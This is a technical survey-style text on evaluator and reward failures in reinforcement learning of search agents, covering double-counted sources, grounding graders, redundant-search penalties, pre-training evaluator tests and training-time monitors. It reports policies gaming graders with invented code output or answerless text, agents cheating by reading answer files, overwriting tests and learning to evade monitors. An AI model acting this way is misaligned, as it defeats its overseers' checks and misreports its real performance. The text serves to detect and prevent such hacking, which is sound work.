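| None | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Exact match | 35.2 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
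| EchoSpec without demonstrations | 45.4 | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |

Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning didn't make the policy any better at resisting false pages, probably because the policy so rarely searched past them that GRPO had little to reinforce. With the demonstrations, removing either the retrieval bonus or the lower reward for unsupported answers made no clear difference when there were eight false pages. So the evidence rewards don't seem to explain why the method worked.

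EchoSpec helped less with abstention. The Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the source was removed and 27.8% when it was in place. That gap was no wider than in the models without this training. Llama-3.1-8B learned to distinguish the two cases much better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions without the source and 25.0% with it, though this result comes from a single run.

Some of the resistance to false claims may come from recognizing how they are written. The Qwen agent switched 19.0% of the time on the test set where the false pages came from the same language model as in training, and 38.8% of the time on the one where they came from a different model. A filter called TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and discards suspicious ones, reduced the untrained model's switching rate to 22.8% over both test sets, lower than EchoSpec's. But the filter can't find the missing source,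 and the untrained model with the filter answered only 9.4% of the questions correctly. EchoSpec with the filter switched 12.8% of the time and answered 19.0% correctly.

On seven ordinary question-answering datasets, EchoSpec got 47.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. But it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions, so its share of right answers across all questions was lower, at 34.9% against 38.4%. Whether that's an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer.

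### Counting copies as separate sources

An agent that keeps searching can still overestimate its evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source reports correctly 80% of the time. If one source supports the claim, it is 80% likely to be true. A second source that confirms it independently raises this to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. Copies of the first source leave it at 80%, however many sites publish them.

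In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) looked for this mistake in 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a check against a reference. In 33% of them, the agent supported its main claim with several web addresses that traced back to one origin. Another 12.5% ignored a conflict between sources. The data came from one service and were mostly in Chinese, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

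An answer-only reward can't detect when an agent counts one source twice. Neither can a check that each citation supports its claim, because every copy supports it. A sign of the problem is a list of citations with the same figures or quotations, often credited to the same agency or company statement. Counting different websites would miss it, because three sites may have republished the same newspaper story. Two newspapers are independent sources if, for example, each interviewed witnesses itself.

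Zhao, Hao and colleagues built a grader that reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations. It runs a series of checks and stops at the first failure, which determines a label from 1 to 7. The reward is (label − 1) / 6.

| Label | What the grader found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim has no valid, relevant citation | 0 |
| 2 | Only one source supports it | 0.17 |
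| 3 | Several sources support it, but they share one origin | 0.33 |
| 4 | The sources conflict and the answer ignores this | 0.50 |
| 5 | The answer misstates what the sources agree on, or mentions a conflict without saying which source takes which side | 0.67 |
| 6 | The answer describes the conflict but weighs the sources badly | 0.83 |
| 7 | The answer passes every check that applies | 1 |

On this scale, an answer that cites one source earns 0.17, and adding a copy of that source raises the reward to 0.33, although the evidence is no better. GRPO would therefore reinforce the double counting that the grader is meant to catch, at least until the policy learns to find independent support.

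If all the support in the retrieved documents comes from one origin, no truthful answer can get a label above 3. Zhao, Hao and colleagues call this the honest ceiling. It makes a good hidden check, because a higher label on such a question means either the grader made a mistake or the policy has learned to present copies as independent sources. They describe splitting their test questions this way but report no results for the split.

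The grader is a small model, Qwen3-4B. Ordinary rollouts contain very few failures at the later checks, so Zhao, Hao and colleagues made their own examples by adding documents to real search results and rewriting the answers. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of website clutter found 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A grader trained on these examples could have learned to detect the added documents instead of judging independence, so the researchers matched their formatting to the real results until the rule found none. After training, the grader labeled 83.9% of 1,160 test answers correctly, compared with 38.3% before training.

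### Training on grounding alone

Zhao, Hao and colleagues then used the grader as the only reward for a policy, Qwen3-8B. The searches and retrieved documents were fixed, so the policy only wrote the final answer. The reward didn't depend on whether that answer was true. After 200 steps, a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, applied the same checks to answers from before and after training on 512 questions.

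| Label | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of this came from learning to cite at all, since the number of answers with no valid citation fell from 186 before training to 20 afterwards. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean rose from 3.88 to 4.32.

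Training hardly improved the policy's ability to tell copies from independent sources. Answers with label 3 fell only from 38% to 35% of those with a valid citation. The policy may have been unable to do better, because it couldn't run another search and some of the document sets may have contained only one origin. The results for the honest ceiling would have helped to settle this. The policy improved more clearly on the later checks, with labels 5 to 7 rising from 30% to 42% of the validly cited answers.

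Gemini gave no rewards during training, so the policy wasn't simply learning to score well with Gemini. But Gemini is less independent than a human reader, because it used the same instructions as the grader and had screened the constructed test examples. An error in the definition of a good answer would affect both models. The labels measure only how well an answer handles the retrieved documents. If two independent sources make the same mistake, an answer that cites both can get a 7.

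### Going through the motions

A reward for the answer alone can also produce too many searches. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes agents that first learn to use their search tools, then make more and more calls while training reward and validation performance get worse. Eventually the agents repeat identical calls. The cause is similar to that of stopping early. The reward doesn't depend on what the searches contribute, so the agent can develop either habit.

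Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the same problem in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. When trained on token F1 alone, the agent issued many redundant queries without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. The book records one practitioner's training on a small budget and gives no search counts for this failure, so it is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how common it is.

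Verma had also tried to reward good research habits directly:

reward = F1 + grounding − search cost − redundancy − invalid tool calls

Each term after F1 has a weight. Grounding measures how many of the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages. An agent can raise its grounding score by copying from them. The search penalty grows with the number of searches, and redundancy measures how similar the queries are.

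At step 500, the agent's average exact match was about 26.8%. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 19.9%, while the reward kept rising, to about 0.50. The grounding score was about 88%. Verma describes the agent as searching a lot to collect points for good behavior, but the log records only about one query per question at this stage. Searching once fits the reward better, because it avoids most of the penalty for searching and all of the penalty for redundancy, and an answer made from the retrieved words earns the grounding points even if it is wrong.

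Around step 1,302, rollouts became so long that the software cut them off, and training collapsed. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse until step 1,416. Verma concluded that the reward structure caused the collapse, because the agent could always earn the other points without answering correctly.

### A gate for good behavior

The fix was a gate like CoEvoKG's, except that it opens gradually as F1 rises:

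reward = F1 + gate × (grounding − search cost − redundancy − invalid tool calls)

gate = F1 / (1 + e^−F1)

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward for looking well researched. The gate is about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1.

As an example with invented weights, suppose good grounding adds 0.27 to the reward and each search subtracts 0.05. On a hard question, the agent is right 25% of the time if it searches once and 30% of the time if it searches four times. Without the gate, one search earns 0.25 + 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.47 on average and four searches earn 0.30 + 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.37, so training favors the agent that gives up early. With the gate, the averages are about 0.29 and 0.32, so the more careful agent scores slightly higher.

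The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that makes twenty useless searches and fails scores 0, the same as one that fails after a single search. The reward therefore doesn't discourage repeated searches on questions that the policy never gets right.

Verma credits the gate with stopping the reward hacking, but the evidence is mixed. In a later experiment, a run without the gate got worse but didn't collapse. That run apparently used Clip-Cov, a method that stops the policy from becoming too predictable, so the original collapse may have had more than one cause. The early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so part of the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% could be noise if those scores came from the early tests. Two larger tests of the best agent gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma treats the difference as unresolved.

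### Penalties that prevent useful searches

Any penalty for searching can discourage a search that the question needs. If each search subtracts 0.05 from the reward, another one is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward for the answer by more than 0.05. The first search in a chain often doesn't do this on its own, because learning that Flannery worked for Hearst doesn't yet give the year. The agent must have learned that the next search will probably lead to the answer.

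A penalty for similar queries has the same risk. The EchoSpec agent searched for "William Randolph Hearst biography" and then for "William Randolph Hearst entered publishing business". A simple word-overlap measure would treat the second query as partly redundant because both contain Hearst's full name, but the second query found the answer. The penalty would have been reasonable if both queries had returned the same passages, so comparing the results as well as the wording would be safer.

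Singh and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to judge each search. A search counts as unique if it looks up people, things or facts that the agent hasn't looked up before. It counts as redundant if the query is very similar to an earlier one and the results overlap. The answer component of the reward then depends on these labels. This lets the developer discourage repetition without penalizing every search, and Singh and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter agent can make more than 20 tool calls when a question warrants it. But an agent could probably avoid the redundant label by searching for something new but irrelevant.

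Before changing the reward, a developer should check whether the agent is allowed to search enough. The software was ending the model's attempts too soon on questions that need several facts, and Verma had been blaming the model for the failures. Raising the limit to four turns and resuming training increased accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

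## Testing an evaluator before training starts

Most of the failures described so far were found during or after training. A developer can check for many of them earlier by running the evaluator on answers already labeled right or wrong, which takes little compute compared with a training run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used 4,000 samples, about 5% of what one of their training runs generates, to measure how often a policy produced 14 kinds of bad answer.

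### Sampling from the policy

The evaluator should be tested on answers from the policy that the developer is about to train, using the questions it will train on. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Testing on a weaker model's answers could therefore make an evaluator look much safer than it is.

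The sampling temperature, search index, and turn and token limits should also match those used in training. One small judge in Wang's experiments accepted 97% of the wrong answers that reached the 256-token limit, and a test with a longer limit would not have revealed this. For a search agent, each sample should be a whole rollout, because grading evidence requires the queries and passages as well as the answer.

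It helps to sample several answers per question, as GRPO does. Wang used eight answers to each of 256 problems.

### Labeling the answers independently

The labels have to come from a source that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the evaluator. For short answers, this can be a reference answer that the evaluator never sees. To label evidence, a person probably has to open the pages and read them.

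A panel of language models is cheaper but less independent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose its training judges by comparing them with a panel's majority vote. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes.

The labels need checking too. Lyu and colleagues labeled answers by using software to compare them with references. A person who labeled 200 answers without seeing the software's verdicts agreed with it on 195. The other five were right answers that the software had rejected because they were in the wrong format, so a judge that accepted them would have appeared to make five false positives.

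### Counting the wrong answers it accepts

A judge can agree with most of the labels and still be useless. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with 90% of the labels but has a false-positive rate of 100%.

A judge's accuracy is a rough guide to whether training with it will improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% improved it. Above that level, accuracy may not be much of a guide. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On hard questions, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

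The developer should therefore report the false-positive rate separately, along with the number of wrong answers used to measure it. If a judge accepts 16 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 10% to 24%. A policy that is right 60% of the time has to produce about 250 answers to give 100 wrong answers. The real uncertainty is larger, because answers to the same question often repeat the same mistake.

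Someone should also read the wrong answers the evaluator accepted, since the same error rate can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger, to the reward for a coding model. When the verifier wrongly accepted 30% of bad programs and wrongly rejected 30% of good ones, the model's best average test score was 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%.

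In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse in this way even when the false-positive rate starts very low.

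An evaluator's mistakes also matter more when the same wrong answer works on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used 64 questions, each with one wrong answer that the verifier accepted, and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Reward hacking increased as more questions shared it, even though the false-positive rate stayed constant. A vague sentence that a judge accepts for any question is therefore more worrying than a mistake about one record distributor.

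### One judge on easy and hard questions

Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.16. If the policy is right with probability *a*, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong is

(1 − *a*) × 0.16 / (*a* × 0.95 + (1 − *a*) × 0.16)

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Policy's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
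|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 64 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 128 | 40% |

There are more wrong answers for the judge to accept on the hard questions, though it is no worse at grading them. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 2.6% to bring the share down to 10% on those questions too.

Training can still succeed with a 40% share, because the judge accepts right answers far more often than wrong ones. If its errors were random, GRPO would on average favor the right answers. The danger is that the judge may accept a particular kind of wrong answer unusually often, since GRPO roughly reinforces any kind of answer that the judge accepts more often than the group's average. In the example, the judge accepts 63% of all answers to the easy questions and 32% of all answers to the hard ones. If it accepts one kind of wrong answer half the time, training discourages that kind on the easy questions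 but reinforces it on the hard ones.

Lyu and colleagues saw this difference in practice. They classed questions as hard if the original model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. When the policy had learned some bad answers beforehand, it went on to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions and in none of 12 on easy ones. A bad answer that the judge accepted got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones.

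Real judges may also make more mistakes on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. If the true-positive rate in the example fell to 0.51 on the hard questions, 56% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The developer should measure the true-positive and false-positive rates at each level of difficulty.

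All these figures apply to the start of training. If the false-positive rate rose to 0.47 during training, as it did for Wang's best judge, the shares in the table would become 25% and 66%.

### Adding bad answers on purpose

The untrained policy may rarely produce the answers that cause trouble later in training, so the developer has to write some of them. The table gives examples for the invented question about where the architect of the Harrow Street Library was born. The right answer is Leeds.

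| Bad case | Example | Correct verdict | Grader likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied passage | Two sentences about the library's opening, with no city | Reject the answer | A check that the sources support each sentence |
| Right answer, irrelevant evidence | "Leeds", citing a page of opening hours | Accept the answer, reject the evidence | Any grader that scores only the answer |
| Several pages from one origin | Three news sites that reprint one press release | Count one source | A check of each citation on its own |
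| Unanswerable question | The index has no page on the architect's birthplace, and the agent names a city anyway | Prefer an admission that the search failed | A judge that can't see the search results |
| Meaningless text | A single bracket, or only the words "Thought process:" | Reject | Some judges that compare answers with a reference |

Each bad test case needs a good counterpart that is identical except that it lacks the fault. Otherwise the evaluator may pass the test by relying on an incidental feature, such as the document formatting that Zhao, Hao and colleagues had to correct.

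The good cases also show whether the evaluator is too strict. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested three open-source checkers on deliberately altered answers. A mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter rules counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether they were wrong depends on the task. A second mathematics checker accepted none of the 60, partly because it could read fewer formats. A checker for structured data rejected all 80 of its bad cases, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so the result doesn't show that it can identify bad answers.

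Unreadable verdicts can be just as misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken judge as the best version. A test should count missing verdicts separately and never replace them with a plausible default.

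Lyu and colleagues decide which faults to fix first by multiplying how often the policy produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it (the false-positive rate). Suppose training uses 256 answers per step. A kind that makes up 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about two, so the first is more urgent even though the judge rejects it more often. In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited the judge, the kind with the highest product was always the first to take over. Ranking by the false-positive rate alone identified that kind in only six of them.

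The researchers had to teach the policy these bad answers before reinforcement learning, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The method therefore predicts which known fault a policy will exploit first, but not whether an ordinary policy will discover a new one in a longer run.

Fixing one fault may delay the problem only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the answer that had taken over in two of the runs, another took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. The developer should repeat the whole test after each fix and add new variants, since a patch might block only the exact wording of the old ones.

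### Setting the threshold on one sample and reporting on another

If the judge gives scores, the threshold that works best on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next, so the final error rates should come from answers that weren't used to choose it. The same applies to changes in the judge's prompt. All answers to the same question should go into the same sample, or the second sample will contain near-copies of answers in the first.

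Wahi's judge rated code quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the same rating as the reference on 12 of them (80%), but with the same prompt it matched only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the 54 include the original 15, the judge matched only 16 of the 39 new ones (41%).

Some of that drop may come from the labels. Engineers rated only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. The test also covered code quality and prompt improvements, not search or reinforcement learning. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be weak evidence, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 93%.

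Wahi also recommends planting a test case that an agent can pass only by cheating. In one set of 47 contract-review cases, agents found files containing the expected answers and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. One case exposed the cheating because its expected answer was a mistake that no sensible reading would produce. Planting such a case could be useful for testing search agents, which might find a public test's answers online.

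### What such tests have caught and missed

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) thoroughly tested the verifier for *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, but a policy still exploited one version of the verifier. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a solution written by a person. It uses exact matching for details like which email the agent replied to, and a language model for free text.

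The researchers altered correct solutions, sometimes keeping them valid and sometimes breaking them, and checked that the verifier judged them correctly. They acknowledge that such checks "only catch anticipated behaviors", so they also labeled 450 attempts by real agents. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A language model that judged each attempt as a whole agreed with 72%, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. These figures imply that about a third of the attempts were successful, and that the language model on its own accepted about a third of the failures, while the verifier accepted only around 1 in 200.

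When Froger and colleagues used the first version of the verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message. The policy filled this message with complicated, code-like text that contained no answer, and the language model inside the verifier accepted it. Adding a general check on the message's style stopped this. Froger and colleagues don't say whether the 450 attempts came before or after the fix, so the high scores may come from the repaired version. Either way, the attempts came from agents running on the benchmark, so they probably contained few of the tricks that a policy learns by training against the verifier.

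The check closest to search training is much smaller. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) train search agents on questions that come with a list of the facts needed to answer them. A judge model, Qwen-Flash, reads what the agent retrieved and identifies the first source that supports each fact, and the agent earns a reward for the step that retrieved that source. People checked the judge on 10 rollouts containing 67 claims. It was right 91.0% of the time about whether the sources supported a claim, and 94.0% of the time about which source supported it first.

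An accuracy of 91.0% means six mistakes in 67 claims. The 95% interval is about 82% to 96%, and it should be wider because the claims come from only ten rollouts. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the six mistakes were false acceptances. In a sample of their training rollouts, the median share of the required facts that an agent found was 42% when its answer was right and 26% when it was wrong. If, in line with those figures, about a third of the 67 claims had support, 45 did not, and the false-positive rate in the sample was between 0% and 13%. Even if the judge accepted none of those 45, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The check makes it unlikely that the judge is badly broken, but it's far too small to find a rare mistake that a policy might learn to trigger.

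Qwen-Flash also graded the final answers in training and on the benchmarks. In its benchmark grading, EG-GRPO scored on average 5.0 and 3.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO for the two model sizes. The human check didn't cover Qwen-Flash's grading of final answers. The risk of grading errors is smaller here because Qwen-Flash was given the reference answer, but an independent grader for the benchmarks would have been better.

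An evaluator can also fail a test without doing much damage in training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model and looked for ones that passed the usual tests but failed a much larger set. The results were a good predictor of which tasks would reward faulty programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). After 400 steps, the policy trained on the usual tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than one trained on the larger set. The rate of false positives didn't grow, and Zhang found no sign of a general trick in the faulty programs. This fits the finding that shared wrong answers do more harm than scattered ones.

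### When a frozen evaluator is a reasonable reward

The table's four conditions for using a frozen evaluator as a reward come from separate experiments, mostly on mathematics and code. Nobody seems to have tested them together on a search agent. An evaluator that meets all four is a reasonable choice for starting a run, but a policy may still find a fault that the test didn't cover.

| Condition | Finding behind it | What to do if it fails |
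|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has a reference answer, or sources that the policy can't write | More than 99% of the answers that Huang and colleagues' rule-based verifiers accepted were correct | Collect references for some of the questions and train on those, or let the evaluator take quotations directly from the source pages |
| It accepts few of this policy's wrong answers, including the deliberately bad ones | In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, policies first exploited the bad answer that they produced and the judge accepted most often, taking both rates together | Fix the most frequently rewarded fault and repeat the test, or raise the threshold and check how many right answers it now rejects |
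| It judges independently of the proposed answer | Making the judge answer first cut Zhou's false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012 | Have the evaluator answer before it compares, or give it a reference if it often answers wrongly |
| The training questions stay within the range of topics and difficulty in the test | Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard questions, and agreement in Wahi's test fell from 80% to 51.9% on a larger set | Leave the new questions out until the evaluator has passed a test on them |

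## Watching a training run and updating the evaluator

An evaluator can pass every test before training and still fail during it, because the policy may start giving answers that the tests didn't include. The reward curve won't show this, so a developer has to record other measurements during the run and decide what to do if they get worse.

### What to log

The most useful addition is a hidden accuracy check, which needs enough questions to detect a change. With 400 questions and accuracy near 40%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points either way, so a small drop between two checkpoints could easily be noise.

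Other measurements help explain why accuracy has or hasn't changed. The table gives invented figures for a run in which the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80, either because the agent has improved or because it has learned to exploit the grader.

| Measurement | Start | Honest improvement | Hacked reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the hidden check | 40% | 52% | 39% |
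| Acceptance by a judge not used in training | 55% | 66% | 63% |
| Copy share | 30% | 28% | 65% |
| Words per answer | 80 | 85 | 30 |
| Abstentions when the index lacks the answer | 30% | 40% | 4% |
| Searches per question | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Independent sources per answer | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Accuracy is the only row that reliably separates the two cases. The outside judge's acceptance rises in both, as it did in Zhou's experiments. The remaining rows depend on the kind of hacking. One of Pham and colleagues' policies hardly copied anything because it wrote vague sentences instead, and an honest agent may search less because its queries have improved. Reading a sample of high-reward answers is usually the quickest way to tell the two cases apart.

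The log should also include tool errors. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe running out of credits for their search service while training the first version of their agent, which writes long research reports. The reward and output length dropped, but the policy kept improving on most benchmarks. The number of tool calls fell early in the run, rose slowly, and fell again after thousands of steps. The researchers suspect the second fall happened because the policy learned to stay within its limits on length and tool calls.

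A log that shows no reward hacking early in a run doesn't rule it out later. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs with a deliberately biased reward. It dates the start of hacking to the first step where two smoothed measures both pass a threshold: the gap between the biased reward and one without the bias, and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut. Policies tended to exploit biases toward a certain tone or certain words early, and a bias toward self-praise later.

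One successful run is also weak evidence that the next will succeed. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the onset of hacking in coding models varied substantially even between repeats of the same training recipe. The rate of hacking before training wasn't enough to predict when hacking would start. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts a range of onset steps. They used it to choose a training curriculum, and the policy trained for 96.6% longer without hacking on the same set of tasks.

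### A training verifier and a reference panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026, measures how a reward diverges from an outside check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A model called the training verifier checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

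GPT-4o-mini served as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used as rewards. On answers from before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on about 92% of the criteria in each field.

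Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues computed an exploitation rate. It covers only the criteria that the verifier accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects six of them, the rate is 60%. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way.

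The exploitation rate can rise without the policy getting worse. Once the policy has learned most of what it can, real improvements become rare, so the verifier's errors make up more of the new credit. In medicine, however, the policy trained with the weak verifier did get worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

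The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same three kinds. Both verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited things that an answer only implied, and accepted a related claim in place of the required one. Each kind made up roughly a third of the errors. A better verifier of the same type may therefore slow the hacking without removing its cause.

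### Stopping without an outside grader

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how likely the same policy would be to write each answer without the rubric:

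gap = average of [log *P*(answer | question) − log *P*(answer | question and rubric)] per token

An answer with an average log-probability of −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it contributes −0.3 to the gap. The gap is normally negative and moves toward 0 as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. With the weak verifier, both peaked partway through the run, while the training reward kept rising until at most 25 steps before the end.

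This suggests a stopping rule. The developer saves a checkpoint and measures the gap every 25 steps, stops when the gap hasn't improved for 100 steps, and returns to the checkpoint with the best gap. The rule needs no outside grader, but it's fairly imprecise. An error of 100 steps is large when quality peaks at step 200, and the researchers trained only once for each combination of subject and verifier.

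The rule also can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept improving almost to the end, so the rule would have let the run continue. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's final answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Logging answer length would have given a better warning here, because the answers became much longer.

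Nobody seems to have tested the gap on a search agent. If the rubric contained only the reference answer, the policy could copy it, and the gap would mostly measure whether the policy could guess the answer. Criteria about how to search would probably work better.

A developer who has reference answers can stop training when accuracy on the hidden check falls. *EvalStop* (2026) tested a similar rule in a simulation of many training jobs sharing a cluster, where separate evaluations were a better guide than the reward model's score. But a measure used to choose checkpoints can't also be the final test. Adding it to the reward is riskier, because the policy can then learn to satisfy it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns about both uses.

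### Penalizing flagged rollouts

Stopping the run gives up whatever the policy might still have learned. Training can instead continue with a monitor, a second model that flags rollouts that look like hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, with ten runs for each set-up. In the paper's main environment, the policy solves programming problems but can also earn the reward by overwriting the tests.

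Without a monitor, every run ended in hacking. Penalizing flagged rollouts helped surprisingly little, and most runs still ended in hacking. With a language model as the monitor, the policy finished slightly better at programming than before training. With a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, it finished slightly worse. Both results were far below those of the same training with the loophole closed.

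During training, the policies learned to avoid detection, which reduced the accuracy of the judge used in training by 43% and that of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well it worked. Simulated monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate, presumably because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn. Four language models had similar accuracy as judges on a fixed test, but the policy solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

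Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but could ruin the policy. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged rollouts from training did less damage but didn't reliably stop the hacking. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Only 60% of those runs ended in hacking, and it began about 70 steps later on average.

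Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, a more sensitive threshold and a stronger judge in two other environments. In medical chat, the policy's rate of agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion fell by 23.2 points compared with no monitor, without reducing performance. In biography writing, the rate of hacking by inventing facts fell by 86.2 points, compared with only 9 points for an improved probe.

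These monitors checked for a known kind of misbehavior. A monitor has much less to flag when a search agent runs an ordinary search and then gives a plausible but wrong name. Monitoring for copying or repeated searches seems more practical.

### Replacing the evaluator during a run

If the evaluator stops being useful while the policy still has more to learn, the developer can replace the evaluator and continue training. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this in stages. One evaluator stays frozen throughout a stage. At the end, a challenger replaces it only if the challenger scores better on a fixed set of human or objective labels. After a replacement, the system deletes all the scores that depended on the old evaluator. The system improves agents by editing their code instead of training their weights, but the same replacement rule could apply to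 training.

On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The new system also added a code reviewer to the search, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from updating that reviewer.

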